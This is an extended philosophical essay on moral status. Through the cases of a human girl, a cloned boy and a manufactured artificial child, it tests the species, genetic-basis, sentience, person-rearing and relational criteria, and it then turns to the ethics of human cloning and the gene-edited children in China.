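### Membership of the human species

On the species criterion, being human is enough for full moral status, so Ben qualifies as easily as Ann does. A few philosophers have also held that being human is necessary, which would exclude Cal however well he thought and felt. But that would also exclude an intelligent alien, so the more plausible version gives full moral status to any being that is human or has sophisticated cognitive capacities. The best argument for the criterion is that it includes every human being, from newborns to Ann after her injury, as the idea of human rights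 seems to require.

Critics call this speciesism and compare it to racism. The philosopher Bernard Williams answered them in *The Human Prejudice*, and Grau (2016) defends his answer in *A Sensible Speciesism?*. Williams started from the claim that there is no cosmic point of view from which anything is important. People who give priority to humans therefore need only believe that humans matter more to us, not that they matter more to the universe. A critic who would replace humanity with rationality or sentience has to explain why those traits count. If the critic says that people value them, the same is true of being human, and if the critic says that they are simply better, that assumes the cosmic point of view Williams rejected.

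Williams also distinguished favoring humans from racism. Racists who try to justify themselves usually turn to false claims about intelligence or character, whereas "it's a human being" is normally someone's whole reason for helping a stranger. Williams admitted that this does not prove that favoring humans is innocent. To show that it makes sense, he imagined aliens, wiser and better than us, who want to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Humans might resist out of loyalty to their species, much as a people may resist a power that wants to absorb it.

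Schwitzgebel and Garza also answer a cruder argument, which they call the objection from otherness. One version, adapted from Thomas Hobbes, holds that beings of different species owe each other nothing until they make some kind of contract. Another holds that people owe most to their families, less to neighbours and fellow citizens, still less to distant foreigners, and perhaps nothing to anyone outside the species. Schwitzgebel and Garza find extreme versions of these views odious, since nobody could excuse torturing an intelligent, self-aware alien on the grounds that it was not human. Against the milder claim that species matters at least somewhat, they say it fetishizes species membership, and they appeal to their imagined society in which artificial people live unnoticed among humans.

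This reply refutes the extreme versions but only partly answers Williams. He wanted people to extend their sympathy to animals, and nothing in his argument would excuse cruelty to Cal. He disagrees with Schwitzgebel and Garza about cases such as a fire in which a neighbour can save only one child, where the loyalty he defends might permit the neighbour to save Ann.

Even so, Cal would not necessarily have a lower moral status, just as parents' special duties to their own child do not lower the status of the child next door. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a being's moral status gives reasons to every moral agent, while a special relationship gives reasons only to those in it. A Martian firefighter would have no loyalty to Ann's species and so no reason of this kind to choose her over Cal.

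If Williams answers that a status binding on both humans and Martians is the cosmic importance he rejects, he can say only that humans care more about Ann than about Cal, not that Cal really ranks below her. Humans might also come to care about Cal. Williams also needs some way to tell good loyalties from bad. Lecture notes on his essay, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, raise the question of why partiality to humans should need no justification when other partialities do.

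Williams's view may not exclude Cal. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objected that species membership is arbitrary because it depends only on chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagined discovering that half the human population is based on silicon, and thought that people would not much mind. Grau agrees about the reaction but replies that Williams meant the everyday concept of a human being, not a biologist's, and that everyone in the story would fall under it. By the same reasoning, so would the unnoticed artificial people. But Cal's neighbours know that a company made him. If that knowledge alone stopped him from counting as human, his status would depend on what his neighbours happened to find out.

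Grau (2010), in *Moral Status, Speciesism, and Liao's Genetic Account*, says that a sensible speciesist treats being human as sufficient but not necessary for this status. On this view, Ann keeps the status after her injury because she is human, and Cal may still qualify on some other ground.

### Rational kinds and the basis for moral agency

Under the species criterion, a Martian with the same impairment as Ann would lack Ann's basis for rights, even though both belong to species whose other members reason well. To avoid this result, some philosophers replace "human" with "member of a cognitively sophisticated species".

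Jeff McMahan's Superchimps example is an objection to the view that a being's moral status depends on the abilities normal for its species. Suppose scientists enhance some chimpanzees until they think as well as humans, and the enhanced animals come to outnumber the rest. Sophisticated thought would then be normal for chimpanzees, so on this view the unenhanced ones would gain a higher status although nothing about them had changed.

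The difficulty is worse for Cal because it is unclear what kind he belongs to. The company might sell one model that matures and another that stays eight. The Cal who never grows up would then belong to a kind that normally becomes rational if his kind is "artificial children", but not if it is his own model. Whether he has full moral status should not depend on which models the company sells.

As Grau reports it, Matthew Liao's criterion is that an organism holds rights if it has the genetic basis for moral agency, meaning the genes that normally enable a being to act on moral reasons. These genes must be active and working together, but the organism need not be a moral agent or have any prospect of becoming one. Liao does not think genes themselves are what matters, so a machine with parts that do the same job would also hold rights. The criterion mentions neither species nor kinds, and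 its main advantage is that it includes virtually all human beings without favouring them for being human. Ann and Ben qualify, and so does Cal if he has the equivalent parts.

Grau objects with the story of Betsy, a girl whom radiation has left conscious but permanently incapable of moral agency. Her doctors first say that the damage only stops the genes that underlie moral agency from working. Months later, they discover that they mixed up the test results and that she is missing one of those genes. On Liao's criterion, she therefore lacks the ground for rights that she seemed to have, even though the doctors were right about how she thinks and feels.

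The makers of the Cal who never grows up could likewise have built in the parts for adult moral judgement and locked them, or left them out. The boy would be the same to live with either way, but he would meet Liao's criterion only if he had the parts.

Grau imagines a lawnmower that has a machine equivalent of the genetic basis for moral agency but is damaged so that it can never think or feel. If that basis grounds rights, the lawnmower would hold them, while Betsy would lack this ground. Grau concludes that the genes are valuable only because they normally produce moral agency, so the agency is what matters.

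Liao can reply that his condition is only sufficient, so Betsy might have rights on some other ground. Grau answers that any other ground broad enough to include her might make the genetic one redundant. Liao also points out that many children with a single-gene defect develop normally if they start a special diet early, which suggests that such defects usually interfere with the basis for moral agency rather than remove it. Real cases like Betsy's would then be rarer, but this does not help with Cal, whose makers can leave out any part they like. Liao (2012) maintains in *The Genetic Account of Moral Status* that Grau's objections do not undermine the account.

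### Cal who reasons but feels nothing

Suppose Cal grows up again, but without feelings. He is conscious, he thinks, and he will one day reason as well as any adult. But nothing pleases or distresses him, and he does not care what happens to him or to anyone else.

DeGrazia holds that a being without the capacity to feel has no moral status, because nothing anyone does can be for its sake. The philosopher Frances Kamm objected with the example of angel-like beings who cannot feel anything but have values and try to act on them. Stopping them would seem to thwart an interest of theirs.

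DeGrazia replies that if the angels care about their aims, failure will frustrate them, which makes them sentient after all, but that if they are completely indifferent, nobody can harm them. He suggests that much of the point of ascribing moral status is to recognise that a being is vulnerable. Even a perfect, all-powerful God, he says, would deserve reverence but have no moral status. He holds this view tentatively and offers unpersuaded readers a weaker criterion, under which a conscious being needs either sentience or values to have moral status.

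A Kantian would disagree with him about the adult this Cal will become. If someone locks the grown Cal in a room to stop him from meeting Ben as he promised, that person treats Cal's decision as worthless, whether or not Cal minds. People can wrong a man without distressing him, for instance by reading his letters and never being found out. But that man would mind if he knew, and the unfeeling Cal would not. It is hard to say whether a being that cannot mind anything can be wronged, and human cases give little guidance.

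### The criteria and the cases

The table shows what moral status each criterion would give by itself. "No" means only that this criterion gives none, though another might. The first Cal is the boy as originally stipulated, whose mind will mature the way Ann's will.

| Criterion | Ann | Ben | Cal | Cal who never matures | Cal who reasons but feels nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience and interests | Some | Some | Some | Some | No |
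| Sentience with a narrative identity | Full | Full | Full | Full | No |
| Rational autonomy by an adult standard | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | No | Not yet |
| Potential for mature reason | Full | Full | Full | No | Full |
| Membership of the human species | Full | Full | Only if "human" includes him | Only if "human" includes him | Only if "human" includes him |
| Membership of a rational kind | Full | Full | Depends on what his kind is | Depends on what his kind is | Depends on what his kind is |
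| Genetic or physical basis for moral agency | Full | Full | Full, if he has equivalent parts | Full if the parts are locked, no if they are missing | Full, if moral agency does not require feeling |

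## Can belonging to a family ground rights?

Most people think it is far worse to kill a baby than a grown dog with roughly the same mental abilities. Neither sentience nor mature reasoning explains this view. To explain it, Tannenbaum and Jaworska (2014) propose that it matters that a baby can take part in a person-rearing relationship, in which someone raises another being with the aim of its becoming a person. They use "person" to mean a being with sophisticated intellectual or emotional abilities, such as reasoning about what to do or caring about someone.

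### How rearing changes what a baby does

The account starts from learning by doing. A beginner at the piano reads simple notes slowly and presses the keys one by one to master the instrument. Tannenbaum and Jaworska write in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that she is better described as playing incompletely than as playing badly. A cat that walks along the keyboard may press the same keys, but it is not playing.

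A baby cannot aim to become a reasoner, so a parent has to have that aim for her. When a father smiles, waits for his daughter to smile and then smiles again, he is teaching her to take turns. Because of his aim, her smile counts as following a rule, which is an incomplete form of adult practical reasoning. If she smiled the same way at a ceiling fan, her smile would not count as following a rule.

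It must be reasonable for the parent to adopt the aim, and the baby's activities must be a feasible means of achieving it. An owner who played the smiling game with his dog, hoping to turn it into a person, would normally be unreasonable. Even if some odd circumstance made his hope reasonable, the game would not turn the dog into a person.

Tannenbaum and Jaworska think that if the capacity to reason raises a being's moral status, the capacity to reason incompletely has the same type of value and also raises moral status. The baby therefore outranks the dog because of what she can already do with a parent's help. The potential criterion appeals instead to what she will be able to do when she is older.

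On this view, a child needs only the capacity to take part in a family relationship, not an actual parent. An abandoned baby has this capacity although nobody is raising her, just as a squash player keeps the ability to play when he has no opponent. Her capacity gives everyone a reason to protect her. Some other views base a child's claims on the relationship itself. The philosopher Eva Kittay, for example, holds that being someone's child is enough for full moral status, but it is unclear why a tie between a mother and her daughter should give a stranger any reason to act.

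Tannenbaum and Jaworska admit that their account shows only that the baby has higher moral status than the dog, not that she has full moral status. Most people would not be satisfied with a theory that left her somewhere between a dog and an adult.

### Would Cal qualify?

At eight, Cal may not need this account, because he cares about his family and Jaworska had earlier suggested that caring is enough for full moral status. The account matters more for a younger Cal, whom the company delivers with a baby's mind that will develop like a human baby's. Tannenbaum and Jaworska devised it to compare babies with animals, but neither of their conditions requires being born or being made of flesh. A mother could reasonably aim to raise this Cal to be a person, and the smiling game would help her do it. He would therefore have the higher status even in the warehouse, before any family had chosen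 him.

Hyodol, a companion doll for old people, does not qualify. Its owner may teach it manners as she once taught her own children, but nothing it does in response brings it closer to being a person. A robot that learned to reason by copying its family but never felt anything would be a harder case, because it might meet both conditions. Whether that raised its status would depend on whether an adult who reasons but feels nothing has moral status. DeGrazia denies that such an adult does, while a Kantian would affirm it.

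The company might also build a Cal who stays a baby for ever. If his mother knew this, she could not reasonably aim for him to become a person. Tannenbaum and Jaworska face the same difficulty with humans whose severe impairments are permanent. They answer that a carer who cannot aim for an end can still use it as a standard. A physiotherapist whose patient will never walk unaided may still measure progress against walking, and so work on standing. A mother whose daughter will never reason like an adult can use mature reasoning as a guide to the next best goal.

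They think this is reasonable because a carer must want her child to flourish, and human flourishing includes developing a mature mind. A dog can flourish fully without a mature mind, so its owner has no reason to adopt the standard.

Whether this helps the permanent baby depends on what flourishing would be for him. As Timmerman and Fischer (2019), in *The Problem with Person-Rearing Accounts of Moral Status*, explain, Tannenbaum and Jaworska leave two accounts open:

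- On the species-norm account, a being's flourishing depends on what is good for normal members of its species. Cal has no species. If each of the company's models counts as a kind, a normal member of his kind is a permanent baby, who lacks nothing.
- On the intrinsic-potential account, the benchmark is the highest capacities that the being has ever had or had the potential to have, which in a living creature depends on its genes. If the makers left out the parts that Cal would need to grow up, he never had that potential.

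He therefore qualifies on neither account. A human baby with the same mind would qualify on the species-norm account, and also on the other account if an injury had caused her impairment.

### The objection from Anomaly, Hadit and Briefly

Timmerman and Fischer think that unequal verdicts of this kind are a reason to reject the account, and their example involves no machines. They imagine Anomaly, a girl born to human parents but with a mutation so large that she belongs to a new species. She looks like any other child, but her mind will never develop beyond that of an average two-year-old. On the species-norm account, a mature mind is not part of her flourishing, because it is not normal for her species. She would therefore have a lower moral status than a human girl with the same mind and prospects.

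Tannenbaum and Jaworska could say that her parents have a duty to raise her like any other daughter. But if a duty can make that standard reasonable whatever the child is like, it could do the same for a pet. If a man's dying, deluded mother begged him to raise her dog to be a person, his agreement might give the dog a higher status. Tannenbaum and Jaworska could also count anyone who looks human as human, but then moral status would depend on appearance. Descent does not help either, because a puppy born to a woman would not have a human's interests.

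The intrinsic-potential account gives different statuses to two babies with similar disabilities. Hadit's disability comes from problems during her development, while Neverdid's comes from a genetic defect. Only Hadit ever had the potential for a mature mind, so only she gets the higher status. Timmerman and Fischer find this distinction arbitrary, especially if doctors may one day be able to correct the defective gene, but they say the account's defenders have to accept it.

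Their last case is a puppy named Briefly. A scientist edits Briefly's genome so that he could develop into a person, but soon reconsiders and reverses the change. Briefly grows up to be an ordinary dog. If having once had the potential to become a person is enough to raise Hadit's status, it should be enough to raise Briefly's too, and it is hard to believe that it does.

Such cases could be routine with machines. The company might have written an update that would let the permanent baby grow up, but never installed it. If an uninstalled update gives him the potential to grow up, his status rose when an engineer finished writing it, although nothing about him had changed. Timmerman and Fischer raise the same worry about a gene-editing technique that could turn dogs into persons but that its inventor locks in a vault. If an uninstalled update does not count, the company can keep his status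 low by not installing it.

Timmerman and Fischer conclude that it is difficult to see how the capacity for person-rearing could have any moral significance. Their cases do not support so broad a conclusion, because none involves a child who can grow up. They do not refute the explanation of why an ordinary baby outranks a dog, or its application to a Cal who will mature. The case for extending that explanation to beings who will never mature is much weaker, and the permanent baby's rights would have to rest on his sentience or some other ground.

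### The relational view of Coeckelbergh and Gunkel

Tannenbaum and Jaworska still locate moral status in a capacity of the individual. The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel reject that approach. Flattery reports in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights* that they object that philosophers disagree about which properties matter and what words such as "consciousness" mean, and that nobody can be certain which beings have the properties. On their relational view, a being has moral status because of its relationships with others and how they respond to one another.

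The view fits how families behave. Parents name and love a newborn without first testing her for self-awareness. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel want philosophers to study how such habits, particularly naming, affect who belongs to the moral community. People rarely eat an animal they have named, and an owner who names her Hyodol and buys it a winter coat has begun to treat it as somebody.

Coeckelbergh has also described the approach more cautiously, as a way of investigating moral status rather than a theory of what it consists in. Read this way, the approach does not imply that a named doll has rights, but it also does not establish what the doll is owed.

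Others apply relational ideas to humans and animals. In 2025 the IACL-AIDC Blog's *The Value of Relationships* argued that moral status emerges from relationships, and that neither individual attributes nor species membership is key. A family described in FEE's *What Makes a Person a Person?* (2016) shows the appeal of this idea. The philosopher Hilde Lindemann's baby sister, Carla, was born with hydrocephaly, a build-up of fluid that impairs the brain, and died before she was two. The family treated Carla as a full member and a person. They could do this without any illusions about her abilities, and few people would want to tell them they were mistaken.

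### The unloved child and the cherished doll

But if Carla's moral status came from her relationships, she would have lost it if her family had left her in a hospital where nobody visited her. That is when she would most have needed someone to respect it.

The same problem arises for Cal. His family tires of him and locks him in the attic, where he is afraid of the dark. Next door, an old woman dotes on her Hyodol doll, which feels nothing. If moral status comes from how others treat a being, the doll has a stronger claim than the boy. The philosopher Kestutis Mosakas makes this objection by comparing Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, with Paro, a robot seal that comforts people with dementia. Only Paro has relationships, but nobody should save it before Crusoe.

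A relationalist can reply that Crusoe must once have had parents, and that anyone who has to choose between him and Paro thereby enters into a relationship with him. This gives Crusoe the relationships he needs, but it makes relationships too easy to form, because the rescuer also has to decide about Paro and so has a relationship with Paro too. To rank Crusoe above Paro, she has to compare the two relationships, and the obvious difference is that Crusoe can suffer and wants to live.

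Another reply is that Cal's family still has a relationship with him, and that locking him in the attic makes that relationship appalling. That is plausible, but the treatment is appalling because he is frightened and lonely. If the family put a Hyodol doll in the attic after years of affection, that might be wasteful, but it would not wrong the doll, which feels neither fear nor loneliness.

Relational theories can also exclude strangers. In *Defending a Relational Account of Moral Status*, Metz (2021) responds to objections that his account denies moral status to intelligent aliens and that it favours incapacitated humans over animals with similar abilities without enough justification. A theory that excluded the aliens might also exclude Cal until somebody took him home.

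The philosopher Paul Showler tries to keep both approaches by using them for different purposes. People with different outlooks often have to agree on rules, as when an ethics board decides what researchers may do to animals. A property such as sentience is useful there because people of most outlooks care about it. A school could do the same if it had to decide how pupils may treat artificial classmates. Attention to relationships, often with the help of novels and films, can lead people to notice features of others that they used to ignore, and so to change which properties they write into their rules.

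Showler asks relationalists to concede that a being's properties can be good reasons for treating it a certain way. When a child asks why he may not pull the cat's tail, "it hurts her" is a reasonable answer. Defenders of properties, in turn, have to give up the claim that some properties give everyone a reason, whatever their outlook. For Showler, which properties count for someone depends on the roles and values by which she understands herself.

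The second concession could be bad for Cal. If his family sincerely thinks that a machine's pain does not matter, his fear may give them no reason to unlock the attic. Showler could answer that people who think of themselves as decent parents are already committed to caring about a frightened child. But a right is supposed to bind all parents, including those who do not think of themselves that way.

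Relationships are more convincing as a way of discovering moral status than as its source. A sister who shares a room with Cal may be the first to notice that he is afraid of the dark, but he was afraid before she noticed and would be even if she had never moved in.

### Cruelty to childlike machines

There may be reasons not to mistreat a doll even if it has no moral status. Kant denied that humans owe animals anything directly, but he still thought that a man who shoots his dog when it is too old to work damages the kindness in himself that he owes to other people. Flattery sets out the argument in steps, which come to this:

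1. People who regularly treat animals badly become more likely to treat humans badly.
2. People ought to avoid whatever makes them more likely to treat humans badly.
3. So people ought to avoid treating animals badly.

Kate Darling, a robotics researcher, and some philosophers extend the argument to robots that look and act like people or animals. The argument seems especially strong for childlike robots. If parents let a boy kick a robot that looks seven years old and begs him to stop, he may find it easier to hit his little sister.

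The first step is a claim about human psychology that needs evidence. In one of Darling's studies, people hesitated to smash a robot after hearing a story that gave it a personality. This suggests that people sympathise with robots, but not that someone who overcomes that sympathy will treat children worse. Some defenders argue instead that a man who enjoys making a childlike doll beg is being cruel, whether or not he ever harms a child. This argument about character needs less evidence, but it assumes that he is indulging a wish to hurt a child rather than playing with a machine he knows feels nothing.

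If the argument works, it could justify parents in forbidding their children to torment the family's doll, and a city in banning people from torturing lifelike dolls in the street. Coeckelbergh adds that people should not damage a robot to which someone else has become attached, out of respect for that person's feelings. A nurse should therefore not damage a patient's Hyodol, even if the nurse finds it irritating.

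Flattery uses "rights" broadly, for any protection that a society gives by law or custom, and calls them indirect rights. But these protections give the doll no claim of its own. For example, a man who illegally demolishes his historic house does not wrong the house.

If researchers found instead that adults who beat childlike dolls became gentler with real children, the indirect argument would support beating the dolls. Many people would find that distasteful, but some might accept it for a doll that feels nothing. Nobody should accept beating Cal, even if it had the same effect, because he would feel every blow and his claim not to be hurt does not depend on how hurting him affects anyone's character.

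The indirect argument also protects the wrong beings, because it depends on resemblance and so gives most protection to machines with children's faces. If the company put Cal's mind into a body shaped like a filing cabinet, kicking it would look much less like kicking a child and would probably coarsen people less, but it would hurt Cal just as much.

Flattery defends the indirect argument against several objections, but he also raises the difficulty that anyone who accepts it has some reason not to produce the robots it would protect. Mistreating a plain box that reminded old people to take their medicine would not be practice in cruelty to a child. Hyodol's makers would have to show that the trust they hope to gain from its childlike face is worth the risk of encouraging such cruelty.

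## What are human clones owed?

Ben ranks equally with Ann on every criterion considered so far. But he may have grounds for complaint that Ann will never have, because someone else has already lived with his genes and people know it.

### A twin born later

The clinic that made Ben copied the genome in an adult's cell, but not the adult's memories, habits or friendships, which aren't stored in a cell's nucleus. Suppose the cell came from his mother's brother Martin, a cellist. Martin can be rehearsing in another city while Ben is at school, and when Ben traps his finger, Martin feels nothing. They are two people, and would be even if Martin had died before Ben was born.

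In *Persons and their copies*, McCarthy (1999) compared a clone to an identical twin born later. The gap between births could be short or very long, and the first twin might die before the second is born. Clinics could produce such twins without nuclear transfer. Savulescu (2005) pointed out in *How will history judge cloning?* that a clinic could split an early embryo, implant one half and freeze the other for years.

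McCarthy argues that sharing a genome does not in itself harm anyone. Suppose scientists discovered that someone with exactly the reader's genes lived five hundred years ago. He expects that the reader would find this a little eerie, become curious about the period, and then return to normal life. The European Parliament has declared that everyone has a right to their own genetic identity, but about three births in a thousand produce identical twins, and nobody thinks that being a twin violates anyone's rights. McCarthy also rejects a geneticist's claim that clones would lack autonomy. If Ben's brain works normally, he will be able to act for reasons as well as anyone else.

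So if being a clone makes Ben's life worse, the cause is likely to be what he and other people believe about it.

### Savulescu and Oderberg on "clonism"

In May 2005, Times Higher Education printed opposing articles by Savulescu and the philosopher David Oderberg before a public debate in London. The debate was about Severino Antinori, a doctor who had announced in 2002 that a woman was eight weeks pregnant with a clone.

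Opponents of cloning often say that a clone would live in the shadow of the original. Savulescu replied that clones' problems would come from how parents, classmates and society treated them. He called this discrimination "clonism" and thought people should respond to it as they do to racism, by changing attitudes rather than preventing the victims' births. He noted that some societies once thought twins evil and killed them at birth. He also held that calling the creation of a clone an affront to human dignity is like saying the same about creating a black person or a woman.

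Oderberg (2005), in *How will history judge cloning?*, called cloning morally repugnant. He listed the dangers to mother and child, the destruction of embryos, and the trade in eggs from women in poor countries. He also asked how confusing it would be for a girl to learn that she was her mother's identical twin. But he objected most to a society that already treats human life as a commodity. He agreed with supporters of cloning that people who accept the freezing and discarding of spare embryos cannot consistently object to cloning, but he took this as a reason to reject those practices too.

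The two philosophers disagree about cloning itself. In a statement for the newsletter BioNews, Savulescu admitted that cloning was still unsafe and that Antinori was playing Russian roulette, but he saw no moral reason for a legal ban once it became safe. Oderberg wanted governments to act before anyone succeeded in cloning a human.

Oderberg and Savulescu disagree much less about the moral status of a cloned child than about that of an embryo. Oderberg objects that cloning would damage young human lives and treat human beings as products, which assumes that clones deserve better. He also calls Antinori's eight-week fetus an unborn child, whereas Savulescu says one benefit of cloning is that parents could make a range of embryos and select the best.

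The charge of clonism is therefore unfair to Oderberg in one respect, because he can condemn the making of a clone without thinking any less of the clone. Savulescu's comparison with racism works better against the argument that cloning is wrong because other people will be hostile to clones, since hostility to mixed-race children was never a good reason to forbid their parents to marry.

But Ben may be in more danger from affection than from hostility. If his mother had Martin cloned because she misses him, she may adore Ben and still wrong him by treating him as Martin.

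### The claim not to be treated as a copy

Some pet owners already mistakenly see cloning as a way to get a pet back. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Texas woman who paid $50,000 for a clone of her dead cat, and a couple who thought keeping their cat's skin cells was almost the same as keeping the cat. A cloned cat is unlikely to suffer from this, but a cloned child can understand that his family hoped for somebody else.

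Ben can reasonably object if his family blames him for Martin's debts, or decides that he must be musical and that his interest in football is a phase. Ann would have the same complaint if her parents had named her after a dead sister and kept comparing the two, so the objection doesn't depend on a right that only clones have. Havstad argues in *Human Reproductive Cloning* that it is wrong to force a shared identity on two people because they share a genome, whether they are twins or clones.

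The philosopher Hans Jonas suggested a related right, the right to ignorance. He feared that a clone would know too much about himself because he knew how the earlier life went. Much of this supposed knowledge would be false, since Ben can't reliably infer his own prospects from Martin's divorce. But some of it could be true. If Martin had a serious inherited disease, Ben would have reason to fear it too, and his parents would have to decide when to tell him.

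### The right to an open future

Joel Feinberg introduced the right to an open future in 1980. Adults have a right to determine the course of their own lives. A child cannot exercise this right yet, but Feinberg argued that others can violate it in advance by making crucial and irrevocable decisions before the child is able to make them. If parents took their son out of school at eight to practise the cello all day, he might be free to choose a career at eighteen but unable to do anything except play the cello.

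Feinberg developed the idea from a court case, *Wisconsin v. Yoder*. Amish parents wanted to withdraw their children from school at 14, two years before the law allowed, because further schooling did not serve the Amish way of life. The parents won. According to Mameli's *Reproductive cloning, genetic engineering and the autonomy of the child* (2007), Feinberg thought that a request to withdraw the children four or six years early would have been illegitimate, because they would almost certainly have ended up unfit for any other way of life.

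Parents cannot keep every option open, since time spent on piano cannot be spent on gymnastics. Allen Buchanan and colleagues therefore interpret the right as requiring parents to help a child develop sound judgement and enough skills to choose from "a reasonable array of different life plans". It is unclear how many plans make a reasonable array, and Mameli thinks the minimum is fairly low. Poor parents can usually offer their children fewer options than rich parents can, but few people think that poor parents violate their children's rights by having them.

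### Havstad and Mameli on limiting cloning

Defenders of cloning usually appeal to reproductive freedom, which they derive from a general commitment to personal liberty. Havstad argues that the same commitment also protects the child's self-determination, so it limits what parents may do. She accepts that people may clone but rejects two common ways of dismissing the harm to the child.

One response is that genes do not fix a person's character. Havstad agrees, but replies that a child can still suffer if her parents mistakenly believe they do. She also notes that people may seek a clone because they wish to recreate someone. Parents who apply to a cloning clinic may therefore be more prone to this mistake than other people.

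The other way relies on the philosopher Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. If Ben's parents had not cloned Martin, they would have had a different child or none, and Ben would never have existed. Cloning has therefore not made Ben worse off, unless his life is so bad that it would have been better never to live. Some defenders of cloning conclude that it has not harmed him, whatever psychological burdens he carries.

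Havstad points out that Parfit found the moral objection to such choices just as strong, and thought it needed a new principle. To show that people already use such a principle, she imagines grandparents who set up a trust fund for future grandchildren. The news leads their children to start families sooner, so the grandchildren who are born are not the ones who would have been born without the fund. Still, it seems right to say the fund benefits the grandchildren.

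Her more practical reply is that the problem arises only for the decision to clone. Once Ben exists, parents who force him into Martin's life make him worse off than he would be if they stopped. This is enough to establish what they owe him, even if philosophers never solve Parfit's puzzle.

Havstad suggests that a review board could ask would-be parents about their motives and explain that a clone is a different person. After the birth, officials would occasionally check that nobody was drastically violating the child's self-determination, and the state could intervene in severe cases.

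Mameli had argued a year earlier that such fears do not justify banning or heavily restricting cloning. To the extent that abilities depend on genes, Ben's range of possible lives is similar to Martin's, so cloning would limit Ben only if Martin had few options himself. Mameli also sees no good evidence that clones would generally feel doomed to repeat an earlier life. They might rebel, and they could learn from observing other clones or reading about twins that people with the same genes can make very different choices. He disputes Habermas's claim that a child can later undo the effects of upbringing but not of genetic design, citing findings that many early influences on the mind are permanent and many genetic effects are reversible.

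He compares a clone to a king's firstborn child. A whole nation expects that child to take the throne, yet nobody forbids kings to have children. The comparison shows that heavy expectations alone do not justify a ban. But some people may think the heir does have a complaint. Also, the nation expects the heir to do a job, whereas Ben's mother might expect Ben to laugh at the jokes that Martin liked.

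No cloned child is known to exist, so the lack of evidence that clones would feel trapped does not show that they wouldn't. Mameli argues mainly from consistency. Society lets parents drill a child in tennis and intervenes only against abuse, so he thinks it should regulate genetic choices similarly. Havstad's board would demand more of people who clone than anyone demands of fertile couples, but adoption agencies also question applicants before they place a child. One can support such screening and still think that Ben has the same status as any other boy. Its value depends on whether a board could identify the parents who want a replacement.

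Ahlberg and Brighouse (2010), in *An Argument Against Cloning*, find a reason for a ban in the needs of children without parents, not in the clone's welfare. They suppose that cloning is safe and that clones have lives well worth living, and they find no argument that it is seriously wrong. But they also deny that anyone has a right to clone. They think adults have a fundamental interest in rearing a child, but that nobody has shown an equally strong interest in rearing a genetically related one. Children without parents urgently need families. If some infertile couples would adopt when they could not clone, allowing cloning would deprive some of those children of a home.

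Ahlberg and Brighouse do not think this reason is conclusive, and they accept that it also counts against in vitro fertilisation. They concede that a ban would unfairly leave infertile people to solve a problem that everyone shares. The strength of the reason depends on how many couples would adopt, a question Ahlberg and Brighouse leave open. A state that accepted their whole argument could still owe Ben everything it owes Ann if he were born anyway.

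### The gene-edited children in China

The nearest real case is that of three girls known as Lulu, Nana and Amy. In 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had created babies with edited genomes, and he later went to prison for the experiment. Like Ben, the girls have genomes that someone intervened in before they were born, and the intervention is known worldwide, although they are not copies of anyone.

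In early 2022 the bioethicists Qiu Renzong and Lei Ruipeng asked the Chinese government to protect the world's first gene-edited babies. According to the South China Morning Post's *Scientists call for China to protect world’s first gene-edited babies*, they sent their proposal to the health commission and the ministries of science and education. The Centre for Global Science and Epistemic Justice's *Report Release -The Ethics of Protecting ‘CRISPR Babies’* quotes them calling the girls a "new group of vulnerable population".

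Global Times reported that the proposal called for regular examinations of the girls' whole genomes and for anti-discrimination policies that would also cover their descendants. The girls' parents, with help from genetics professionals, would tell them about the editing once they turned 18. The Progress Educational Trust reported that Qiu and Lei wanted He to be financially, morally and legally responsible for the girls' health and wellbeing, and his former university to be responsible for costs.

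Mallapaty (2022) reported in *How to protect the first 'CRISPR babies' prompts ethical debate* that scientists welcomed the discussion, but that many feared the plan would lead to unnecessary surveillance. Special protection could also stigmatise the girls. If a girl keeps missing school to have her genome sequenced at a centre for edited children, her classmates will ask why, and she may face the discrimination that the plan is supposed to prevent.

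This objection is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. He can pay for a girl's treatment without anyone at her school hearing of it. Medical checks are justified if doctors have reason to expect a problem, just as they are for a child with a family history of heart disease. Lifelong sequencing is harder to defend, because it partly benefits researchers, and a grown woman should be able to refuse it. Waiting until she is 18 to tell her means her doctors will know something important about her for years before she does.

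Ben would be in a similar position. Many cloned animals have poor health, so doctors would have good reason to examine him often. But the visits Havstad proposes could backfire. If an official comes every year to ask whether Ben feels free to be himself, and never asks Ann, he may conclude that something is wrong with him.

### Clones made for their organs

In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Never Let Me Go* (2005), cloned children grow up in an English boarding school. As young adults they donate their organs, one after another, until they die. Some of their teachers collect their art to show the outside world that the children have souls.

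The clones feel, reason, fall in love and hope for more time. They therefore meet every criterion that Ben meets, and readers do not need the art to see that they are wronged. Making the clones for their organs does not give the makers a right to take those organs. McCarthy holds that doctors may not take an adult clone's organs for the original, just as they may not take another adult's organs for a parent or sibling.

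In a milder case, a couple clones their sick daughter so that the baby can donate stem cells to her, a use of cloning that Savulescu mentions with approval. Whether they wrong the baby depends on what they take from her and how they treat her. They may let her give her sister some bone marrow if they could properly let any of their children do so, but the fact that she is a clone doesn't entitle them to take a kidney. They still have to bring up the clone if the treatment fails.

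### Human bodies that cannot feel

Scientists have recently discussed growing human bodies that nobody could wrong in this way because they would have no minds. *Ethically Sourced “Spare” Human Bodies Could Revolutionize Medicine* (Charlesworth, Greely and Nakauchi, March 2025) proposes using stem cells to make "bodyoids", bodies without any possibility of consciousness or perception, for research and as a source of organs. Charlesworth and colleagues blame many of medicine's failures on a shortage of ethically sourced human bodies, but they call the ethical concerns substantial, especially for human bodyoids.

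A year later, MIT Technology Review reported that John Schloendorn, the founder of the Californian company R3 Bio, had pitched "brainless clones" as backup bodies. Slashdot's *Startup Pitches 'Brainless Clones' To Serve the Role of Backup Human Bodies* quotes the magazine's description of a baby version of the customer, with only enough brain to stay alive, kept in case the customer needs a kidney or liver. In public, the company says it wants to make monkey "organ sacks" as an alternative to animal testing.

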